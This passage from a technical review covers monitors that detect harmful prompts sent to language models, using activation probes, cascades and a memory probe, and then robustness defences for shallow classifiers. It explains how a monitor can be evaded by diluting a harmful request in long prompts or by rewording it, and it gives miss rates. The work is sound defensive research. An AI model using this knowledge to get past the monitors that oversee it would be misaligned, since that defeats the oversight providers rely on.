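Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a cascade with two thresholds to detect prompts about cyberattacks. The system accepts prompts with low probe scores, flags those with high scores, and sends the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general language model. The cascade made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Error was lowest when it sent about 8% of prompts to Flash, although the error bars are wide. Sending more increased the error because the probe correctly classified some prompts that Flash got wrong.

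The second stage can even be part of the probe. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, extend the linear score to a polynomial,

s = b + w·z + Σ λᵣ(uᵣ·z)² + …,

where z is the average of the activations over the prompt, and the weights λᵣ and vectors uᵣ are learned. The squared terms capture combinations of activations that a linear score has to treat separately. Training adds one degree at a time and leaves the earlier terms fixed, so the first part remains an ordinary linear probe. The monitor stops as soon as the partial score is clearly high or clearly low, and computes further terms only for doubtful prompts. For some language models and some kinds of harmful prompt, the polynomial was up to 10% more accurate than the linear probe. Stopping early gave about the same accuracy as computing every term, at little more than the linear probe's cost.

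### From short prompts to long ones

Averaging over the prompt works only if the prompt is short. Gemini accepts about a million tokens, enough for several software projects, and a harmful request may take up only a few lines of the prompt.

Suppose a probe averages its scores over all the tokens in a prompt, and 100 harmful tokens score 5 each while harmless ones score −1. In a prompt of 200 tokens, the average is 2, and the probe flags it. If the same harmful tokens are surrounded by code in a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is −0.999, and the probe misses them. The code lowers the average as innocent words lower the score in a linear spam filter, and the attacker doesn't have to choose it carefully.

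An attention probe replaces the plain average with a weighted one whose weights depend on the activations. If the probe learns to give each harmful token in the example 400 times the weight of a harmless one, the harmful tokens make up 99.8% of the total weight in the short prompt but only 4% in the long one, where harmless tokens still dominate the average.

Taking the maximum instead of an average removes the dilution. It also gives a limited form of monotonicity. Text added later cannot lower a maximum already reached, because in models like these the activations at a token depend only on the text up to that point. Text placed before the request can still lower the maximum, since it can change the activations at every later token.

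If a single token can trigger the alarm, longer prompts cause more false alarms. If each token of harmless text had an independent one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, a 1,000-token prompt would set off an alarm 0.1% of the time and a 900,000-token prompt 59% of the time. As a compromise, Kramár and colleagues computed an attention-weighted average within every window of 10 tokens and took the highest result. This reduces the influence of a single odd token but still lets a short harmful passage stand out.

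Nearly all the probes were trained on short prompts and tested on long ones, which averaged more than 900,000 tokens in the harmless set. The table gives percentages. "Rewritten attacks" are attacks that a language model reworded to get past the monitors.

| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Known jailbreaks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average | 99.1 | 0.5 | 70.5 | 47.6 |
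| Linear, highest moving average | 1.7 | 13.6 | 3.0 | 14.2 |
| Attention | 87.9 | 0.0 | 2.4 | 43.4 |
| Maximum per attention head | 0.4 | 7.8 | 5.2 | 44.8 |
| Highest 10-token window | 3.0 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 42.5 |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 1.3 | 1.2 | 3.3 | 35.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1 | 0.7 | 8.7 | 20.7 |

The attention probe missed only 2.4% of the known jailbreaks but 87.9% of the long attacks, so tests on short prompts can be badly misleading. Training it on long prompts fixed this without any change in design, but cost 22 times as much because the activations for so many tokens don't fit in the training hardware's memory. The window probe got most of the same benefit from training on short prompts alone. Kramár and colleagues also ran an automated search for new probe designs, and it too produced designs that take a maximum.

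The linear probe with a moving average missed the fewest rewritten attacks, but it flagged 75% of a small set of harmless conversations about security. The average gave the newest token half the weight (α = 0.5), so it smoothed the scores only weakly.

These probes monitor only what users send to the model. Google has put probes based on this work into the public versions of Gemini.

### A probe with a memory

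In long sessions, a monitor also has to identify which part is harmful. A coding agent, a language model that runs commands on a computer, may work for hours on ordinary tasks and receive one request to break into a system. If the agent refuses, the alarm should stop so that the session can continue. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe built for this at Reflection AI to monitor its 501-billion-parameter model Beam.

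The probe takes 5,120 activations from one layer and reduces them to 64 numbers. It then updates a memory of 128 numbers by a rule much like the moving average,

mₜ = (1 − gₜ) mₜ₋₁ + gₜ cₜ.

The probe uses gₜ instead of the constant α. It computes gₜ and the new content cₜ from the current token, separately for each of the 128 numbers, so it can keep an early sign of harmful intent for thousands of tokens or drop it immediately. The final score is a linear function of the memory. The probe has about 350,000 parameters, which is large for a probe but very small for a neural network.

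A language model divided 52,387 training sessions into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation, and labelled about a million of these chunks as harmful or harmless. In a matched comparison, probes trained on these labels were far better at locating harm than probes trained with one label per session, but slightly worse at recognising that a session contained harm.

Alfano and colleagues set each monitor's thresholds so that it flagged at most 5% of harmless validation sessions. The text monitor was Kimi K3, a large language model, which scored one chunk at a time with the preceding conversation as context. The next table gives results on new sessions, in percent.

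| Monitor | Harmful chunks detected | Harmless chunks flagged | Harmful sessions detected | Harmless sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe with memory | 93.1 | 10.8 | 94.1 | 5.4 |
| Small network without memory | 83.3 | 8.7 | 92.7 | 5.3 |
| Attention probe | 88.4 | 16.7 | 93.0 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 72.7 | 7.2 | 92.6 | 5.9 |

The probe leads by 20 points on chunks but by only 1.5 points on whole sessions. A provider that only wants to know which sessions to investigate would gain little accuracy from the probe, though it would save the cost of running Kimi K3. The lead on chunks matters more to a provider that wants to interrupt the harmful step and let the rest of the session continue, but the probe's first alarm came after the first harmful chunk in 28% of harmful sessions.

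Part of the probe's lead may come from the labels, because the same labelling process produced the training and test data. The probe could learn the patterns in those labels, while Kimi K3 had only a written policy to follow. On a separate set of single requests, Kimi K3 detected 75.5% of the harmful ones and flagged 2.9% of the harmless ones, while the probe detected 78.7% and flagged 5.7%. All three text monitors in the study outperformed the probe on this set at low false-alarm rates.

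Alfano and colleagues measured the benefit of varied training data by training two versions of their probe. One learned only from sessions produced by their own automated attacks, and the other from about the same number of chunks drawn from a mixture that included real use and outside suppliers. They scored each version on how well it ranked chunks at false-positive rates up to 10%, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Training on the mixture raised the score on real and supplied sessions from 0.698 to 0.836 and lowered the score on automated attacks only from 0.937 to 0.930.

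To measure the delay, Alfano and colleagues ran Beam on four graphics processors with 64 simultaneous users and held back each token until its probe score arrived. With the probe on a fifth processor, the system produced 0.6% fewer tokens per second, or about 20% fewer per processor, because the fifth ran only the probe. When the probe shared one of the four, output fell by 4.8%, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Moving activations and waiting for scores take time, even though a probe adds almost no arithmetic.

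### Attacks made for the monitor

The three companies tested their monitors against attackers who got different amounts of feedback, so the results can't be compared directly. Anthropic paid people to attack the complete system, and they could change their approach when it refused. They spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the system with the probe and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. No attack got answers to all eight questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. The two-stage system without a probe had also passed that test, but experts outside the paid programme later beat it with considerable effort and automated tools.

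Google DeepMind's attacker was a language model that reworded each harmful prompt once. The researchers counted a rewording only if the answer was still harmful. The chosen window probe missed 42.5% of these attacks, and Flash missed 20.7%. Kramár and colleagues say that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. In an earlier version of the test, the attacker had ten turns and was told after each one whether it had got past the monitor. This worked no better than ten independent first attempts. The feedback seems to have helped that attacker little, though a more capable one might benefit more from it.

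Weighting false alarms more heavily reduced the share of ordinary short prompts that the window probe flagged from 0.7% to 0.2%, but raised the share of rewritten attacks that it missed from 42% to 70%.

Reflection AI's figures look much better, but they come from a weaker test. An automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan had already attacked Beam without the probe, and 8.27% of its 15,507 attempts succeeded. Alfano and colleagues replayed the successful attacks with the probe running. It flagged 1,171 of the 1,282 before the answer began and another 24 during the answer, which left 0.56% of all attempts successful and unflagged. The attacker never learned what the probe would flag, so it could not adapt. An attacker also needs only one success per goal, and the probe reduced the number of goals with at least one successful attack from 77 to 16, out of 88.

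## Defences from image research under a time limit

Some of the best-known defences for image classifiers add computation for every input, for example by classifying many noisy copies of it. A photo-labelling service often has time for this, but a trigger that must process 30 million events a second may not.

Work done in training doesn't count towards the time limit. Trees with robust splits and networks with Lipschitz bounds classify inputs about as fast as ordinary ones. Retraining kernel SVMs on attacks, however, can also slow down the finished model. Meyers, Löfstedt and Elmroth (2024), in *Massively Parallel Evasion Attacks and the Pitfalls of Adversarial Retraining*, attacked SVMs with PGD and retrained them with the altered inputs added to the training data. Training time grows roughly with the square of the number of examples, so if each round doubles the training set, five rounds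 make training about 1,000 times slower. The number of support vectors also grows with the training set, which slows down every decision.

Even so, retraining did not reliably prevent the SVM from misclassifying inputs with high confidence. These tests assumed a strong attacker who had full knowledge of the model and could move each feature by one standard deviation.

### Voting over noisy copies

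Randomized smoothing replaces a model's decision with a vote. The system makes many copies of the input, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every feature of each copy, classifies all the copies and returns the most common class. Suppose there are two classes and a share p of all possible noisy copies falls in the winning one. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that no change with a Euclidean length below

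R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the vote, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25, the radius R is 0.32 if p is 90% and 0.58 if p is 99%. (With more classes, *Position* (2025) gives the radius as half of σ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)), where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of the two leading classes.)

The proof works for any model, including trees, which have no useful gradient. The noisy copies of two nearby inputs overlap so much that their vote shares can't differ by much, whatever the model does with them.

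A finite number of copies gives only an estimate of p, so the certificate uses a lower limit that exceeds the true p at most, say, 0.1% of the time. Even if all 1,000 copies agree, this limit is 99.3%, so the radius is at most 2.46σ. The maximum is 1.50σ with 100 copies and 3.81σ with 100,000, a typical number in image research.

For a linear model, the vote adds nothing, because dividing the score by the norm of the weights gives the same radius exactly. The example with weights (2, −1, 0.5) had a score of 1.0 and a Euclidean distance of 0.436 from the boundary. With σ = 0.25, the model flags 96% of the noisy copies, and the formula gives a radius of 0.25 × 1.75, which is also about 0.436.

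### How many copies fit

The muon network in LHCb's trigger takes 0.09 microseconds per event, so 1,000 copies would take 90 microseconds, about seven times as long as the whole first stage, which takes 13. But the limit is on the total event rate. *Seeding and Matching algorithms for the first GPU-based High Level Trigger* (2026) reports that the system has about 500 graphics cards, and that each must process more than 60,000 events a second, or one every 16.7 microseconds. That leaves about 3.9 microseconds spare per event. With 1,000 copies, the system would need about 3,000 cards.

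Slower systems allow more time for a defence. *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) timed LightGBM and random forests on one processor core, against a limit of 100 microseconds per network flow. *Cyberattack Detection in Virtualized Microgrids Using LightGBM and Knowledge-Distilled Classifiers* (2026) gives a recommended window of 20 to 50 milliseconds for detecting attacks on small local power grids. The last row of the table applies the 20-millisecond window to the flow classifiers from the first paper.

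| System | One input | 1,000 copies | Time available | Copies that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LHCb muon network | 0.09 µs | 90 µs | 3.9 µs | about 40 |
| Flow classifier, 10,000 flows a second | 8.6–37.3 µs | 8.6–37.3 ms | 100 µs | 2–11 |
| Flow classifier, 20 ms to respond | 8.6–37.3 µs | 8.6–37.3 ms | 20 ms | about 540–2,300 |

With 40 copies, the radius can't exceed 1.0σ even if they all get the same label, and generating the noise would take some of the spare time. In the last row, 1,000 copies fit within the time limit in most cases, but one core could then process only 27 to 116 flows a second. A budget of tens of milliseconds is enough only if few inputs arrive at once or the operator adds processors.

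*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) reduced the number of copies for an image classifier from 2,000 to 51. It kept 50 for the vote and replaced the other 1,950, which supplied the certificate, with a single pass and a threshold calibrated in advance. The method certified 56% of images, compared with 70% for ordinary smoothing. For the muon network, 51 copies would take 4.6 microseconds, slightly more than the spare time.

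The guarantee is weaker, though. It limits wrong approvals to an average of 5% over all inputs, whereas an ordinary certificate covers each input separately. In the European card data, 0.17% of payments were fraudulent, so the average could stay below 5% even if the certificate was wrong about every fraudulent payment.

### Noise on counts and categories

Gaussian noise suits pixels and voltages, which can take almost any value within a range, much better than it suits network data. In *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, Li (2026) scaled each feature by its full range and used σ = 0.25. Counts such as packets and bytes have a range of at least 10,000, so the noise has a standard deviation of at least 2,500. It typically turns a flow with four packets into one with thousands, or into one with a negative count that the program raises to zero.

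A control bit in a packet header is either 0 or 1. An attacker who sets one moves the input by 1, far beyond the radius of 0.05 that Li mainly reports, so the certificate does not cover that attack. One of the datasets numbers 66 network services in an arbitrary order, which puts neighbouring services about 0.015 apart. A radius of 0.05 therefore covers a switch to any of the three services on either side, but to no others.

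Li tested mainly language models, but also boosted trees. The table gives the percentage of flows that the smoothed trees classified correctly with a radius of at least 0.05. The noise affected either all features or only those an attacker can set directly.

| Dataset | XGBoost, attacker's features | XGBoost, all features | LightGBM, attacker's features | LightGBM, all features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
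| CIC-IDS-2018 | 53 | 73 | 37 | 17 |
| HIKARI-2021 | 67 | 73 | 80 | 87 |
| RT-IoT2022 | 74 | 3 | 67 | 18 |

Restricting the noise should help because it leaves the server's replies untouched, but it helped in only three of the six comparisons. The trees had not been trained on noisy data, which may explain some of the erratic results. The radius is also small. An attacker who can move each of 14 features by 0.05 can cover a Euclidean distance of 0.05 × √14, or 0.187.

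Newer certificates set separate limits on changes to numbers and categories. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) tested one on a linear SVM with census data. The method certified over 30% of records at a numerical radius of 1.9 when the attacker could change no categories, but none beyond a radius of 0.75 when the attacker could change two.

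### An exact vote for one-split trees

For decision stumps, the system can calculate the vote without drawing any noisy copies. The calculation in *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2022) relies on each stump testing only one feature and on the noise being independent across features.

Suppose the earlier stump example, with x₁ = 0.50 and x₂ = 0.30, has a starting score of −1.0 instead of 0.3. The stumps on x₁ contribute 0 below 0.45, 1.2 from 0.45 to 0.55 and 0.7 above 0.55, and x₂ contributes 0.8 from 0.25 upwards. The total is 1.0, so the model flags the input. With σ = 0.05, the noisy x₁ falls in the middle interval 68.3% of the time and in each outer interval 15.9% of the time, while the noisy x₂ stays above its threshold 84.1% of the time.

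The score is positive when x₁ is in the middle interval, or when x₁ is in the upper interval and x₂ is above its threshold. So p = 0.683 + 0.159 × 0.841 = 0.816, and the radius is 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045. The original model's decision changes at a distance of 0.05, but the certificate applies to the smoothed model.

With many features, there are too many combinations to enumerate, so Horváth and colleagues round the stumps' outputs to a grid of about 100 values and add one feature at a time, keeping a table of how likely each total is. Since p is exact for this rounded model, the certificate has no sampling error. On the handwritten 2s and 6s, it covered 89.6% of images at a Euclidean radius of 0.8, compared with 23.0% for an earlier method.

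The calculation took about 0.65 milliseconds per image. That is fast enough for many payment or email systems, but it is about 50 times as long as the muon trigger's total time per event.

The method works out how much each category could change the score, rather than adding noise to categories. It assumes that the attacker picks the most damaging ones. On German credit records, balanced accuracy was 74.1% with no changes. The method could guarantee 52.7% if an attacker changed any one category, and 29.3% if the attacker changed any two.

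The stumps have to learn from noisy data. On the breast cancer data with σ = 1, stumps trained on clean data classified only 26.3% of cases correctly once the vote replaced their ordinary decision, while stumps trained for the noise classified every case correctly. The exact calculation also works for single deeper trees, but not for ensembles of them, so it doesn't apply to most XGBoost and LightGBM models in use.

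### Rounding and binning

Another defence rounds each feature to one of a few fixed values, so that a small change often disappears. This takes one simple operation per feature, which is fast enough for almost any deadline.

*Defending against Whitebox Adversarial Attacks via Randomized Discretization* (2019) added noise to each pixel and then replaced it with the nearest of a few typical values. This works very well on handwritten digits, because most of their pixels are close to 0 or 1. When an attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.1, the defence raised a small network's accuracy from 12.0% to 94.4%.

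Features spread evenly between 0 and 1 benefit much less from rounding. Suppose a linear model has ten such features, each with a weight of 1, and an attacker can lower each by 0.05. Without rounding, the score falls by 0.5. With four bins of width 0.25, only the 15% of values just above a boundary change bins, but each of these falls by 0.25. The score then falls by an average of 10 × 0.15 × 0.25 = 0.375, so rounding removes only a quarter of the attack's effect. An attacker with many inputs to choose from can pick one with several values just above a boundary.

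Chen, Wu and colleagues found in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) that even refined versions of pixel discretization resisted strong white-box attacks poorly, and argued that the defence is unlikely to work on any but the simplest datasets. Rounding also hides the gradient, so tests with weak attacks overstate its benefit. It removes detail too, and in *Discretization based Solutions for Secure Machine Learning against Adversarial Attacks* (2019), reducing inputs to four levels lowered accuracy on unattacked inputs by about 6%.

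A decision tree already treats all values between two thresholds the same, so rounding its inputs helps only if the bins keep thresholds away from the data. Robust splitting does that more directly.

### Declining to decide

A system can also refuse to classify inputs that look unlike its training data. Few studies have tested this on tabular models. Dyrmishi and colleagues found 18 studies that tested adversarial training, but only one defence designed specifically for tabular data, Debicha and colleagues' detector of altered network flows.

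A separate detector adds at least one more small model to every decision. A random forest can do without one, because disagreement among its trees can signal that a decision is unreliable. *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (2026) describes a method by Smutz and Stavrou that returns "uncertain" when too few of an ensemble's members agree. Counting the votes takes almost no extra time.

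Suppose the system calls a file malicious if at least 70% of the trees vote that way, harmless if at most 30% do, and uncertain otherwise. To get a file accepted, an attacker has to push the vote down to 30% instead of just below 50%. This is a stricter threshold, except that ordinary files in the uncertain band go to a slower check instead of being blocked. A network switch has no slower check to send them to. A particle trigger has a further problem, because the unusual events may be the ones physicists most want to keep.

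Outlier tests catch crude attacks such as FGSM more easily than attacks that minimise the change to the input. An attacker who knows about the test can also aim for typical values, as the 2013 attack on PDF detectors did by using a density term.

Many malware scanners already use a detector for drift, meaning gradual changes in the files they receive. Yang, Lie and Papernot (*Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, 2026) attacked such detectors together with the classifiers they support, and found that attacks designed for the classifier work differently against the detector. Testing the classifier alone therefore doesn't show how well the combination resists attacks.

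### Several models or a random one

An attack that fools one model may fail on another, so image researchers often combine several models. One method trains the models to rank the less likely classes differently from one another. This can't help a fraud model or spam filter, which has only two classes and so only one less likely class to rank.

Averaging linear scores gives another linear score with averaged weights. The operator can store the average as a single linear model that takes no longer to run, but the exact distance formula still applies to it. Averaging ten tree ensembles or neural networks takes about ten times as long as running one.

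The method in *Feature Partitioning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2020) suits shallow models better. It trains trees on separate sets of features, so changing one feature can affect only the trees trained on its set. If each of 11 trees has its own features and 8 flag a payment, an attacker who changes two features can flip at most two votes, so at least 6 of the 11 still flag it. Certifying the prediction requires only counting the votes. But each tree has less information, and one action, such as padding a packet, may change several features, which therefore belong in the same set.

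Random switching keeps several models in memory and picks one at random for each input, which takes little more time than running a single model. *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (2025) describes a related design that regularly changes a pool of neural networks and combines their decisions.

Keeping the current model secret gives only limited protection, because attacks transfer. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) measured how well attacks on one model worked against a copy retrained from a different random start. With 10 bytes changed, 35% succeeded, compared with 90% when attacks were prepared on the target itself. But attackers who trained more surrogate models came close to 90%. Attackers can also try repeatedly. If the system draws a new model each time and each attempt independently has a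 35% chance of success, five attempts give an attacker an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

### Learning from a robust large model

Distillation moves nearly all the cost into training. A large model, the teacher, first learns to resist attacks, and a small one, the student, then learns to imitate it. One common version trains the student S to minimise

α · KL(S(x′), T(x)) + (1 − α) · L(S(x), y),

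where T is the teacher, x′ is an altered version of the input x with true class y, and α sets the balance between the two terms. KL measures how far apart two sets of class probabilities are. The student therefore learns to answer an altered input as the teacher answers the original.

In *Attention-based Adversarial Robust Distillation in Radio Signal Classifications for Low-Power IoT Devices*, Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues (2025) show why a small network may need to learn from a larger one, called its teacher. After ordinary adversarial training, their large network, with 801,675 parameters, was 63.1% accurate under an attack with a tenth of the power of the background noise. Their small network, with 230,699 parameters, was 50.8% accurate. They report that the small network was more robust when trained with their distillation method, which also copies how the teacher weights different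 parts of the signal, than with adversarial training or four other distillation methods. The small network is still far larger than the trigger networks at LHCb, which have about 500 parameters each.

A teacher can also mislead. It learned to resist attacks on itself, and may give wrong answers to inputs altered to fool the student.

*Knowledge Distillation for Real-Time Classification of Early Media in Voice Communications* (2024) used distillation to train boosted trees to imitate a deep network that identifies sounds on a phone line before anyone answers. The time to classify one second of audio fell from 68 to 1.74 milliseconds. But the network had no special robustness, and the reported gain was in speed. A tree's score jumps at its thresholds even if the network's score changes smoothly, so robustness may not carry over unless the trees also train on altered inputs.

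*Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings* (2023) transfers part of a robust model instead. A neural network learns to represent each category as a list of numbers that resists attacks, and a tree model then uses these numbers as inputs. At prediction time, getting the numbers requires only a table lookup.

### Costs and evidence compared

| Defence | When its cost is paid | Suitability for shallow models | Evidence |
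|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing with sampled copies | Every input, often 1,000 times over | No gain for linear models; poor for counts and categories | 3% to 87% certified accuracy for boosted trees on network data |
| Exact smoothing | Every input, about 0.65 ms | One-split trees, including those with categories | 89.6% certified on handwritten 2s and 6s |
| Rounding and binning | Every input, very little | Useful if values lie far from bin edges | Strong on digits; poor on harder images |
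| Rejection | Every input, plus a slower check for some | Useful if a slower check exists | Catches crude attacks; misses many subtle ones |
| Trees on separate features | Mostly training | Good if each action changes few features | Guarantee from counting votes |
| Random switching | Training and memory | Weak against surrogates and repeated attempts | Success of one-surrogate attacks 35%, against 90% for direct attacks |
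| Robust distillation | Training | Plausible for very small networks; uncertain for trees | Gains on a compact radio classifier |
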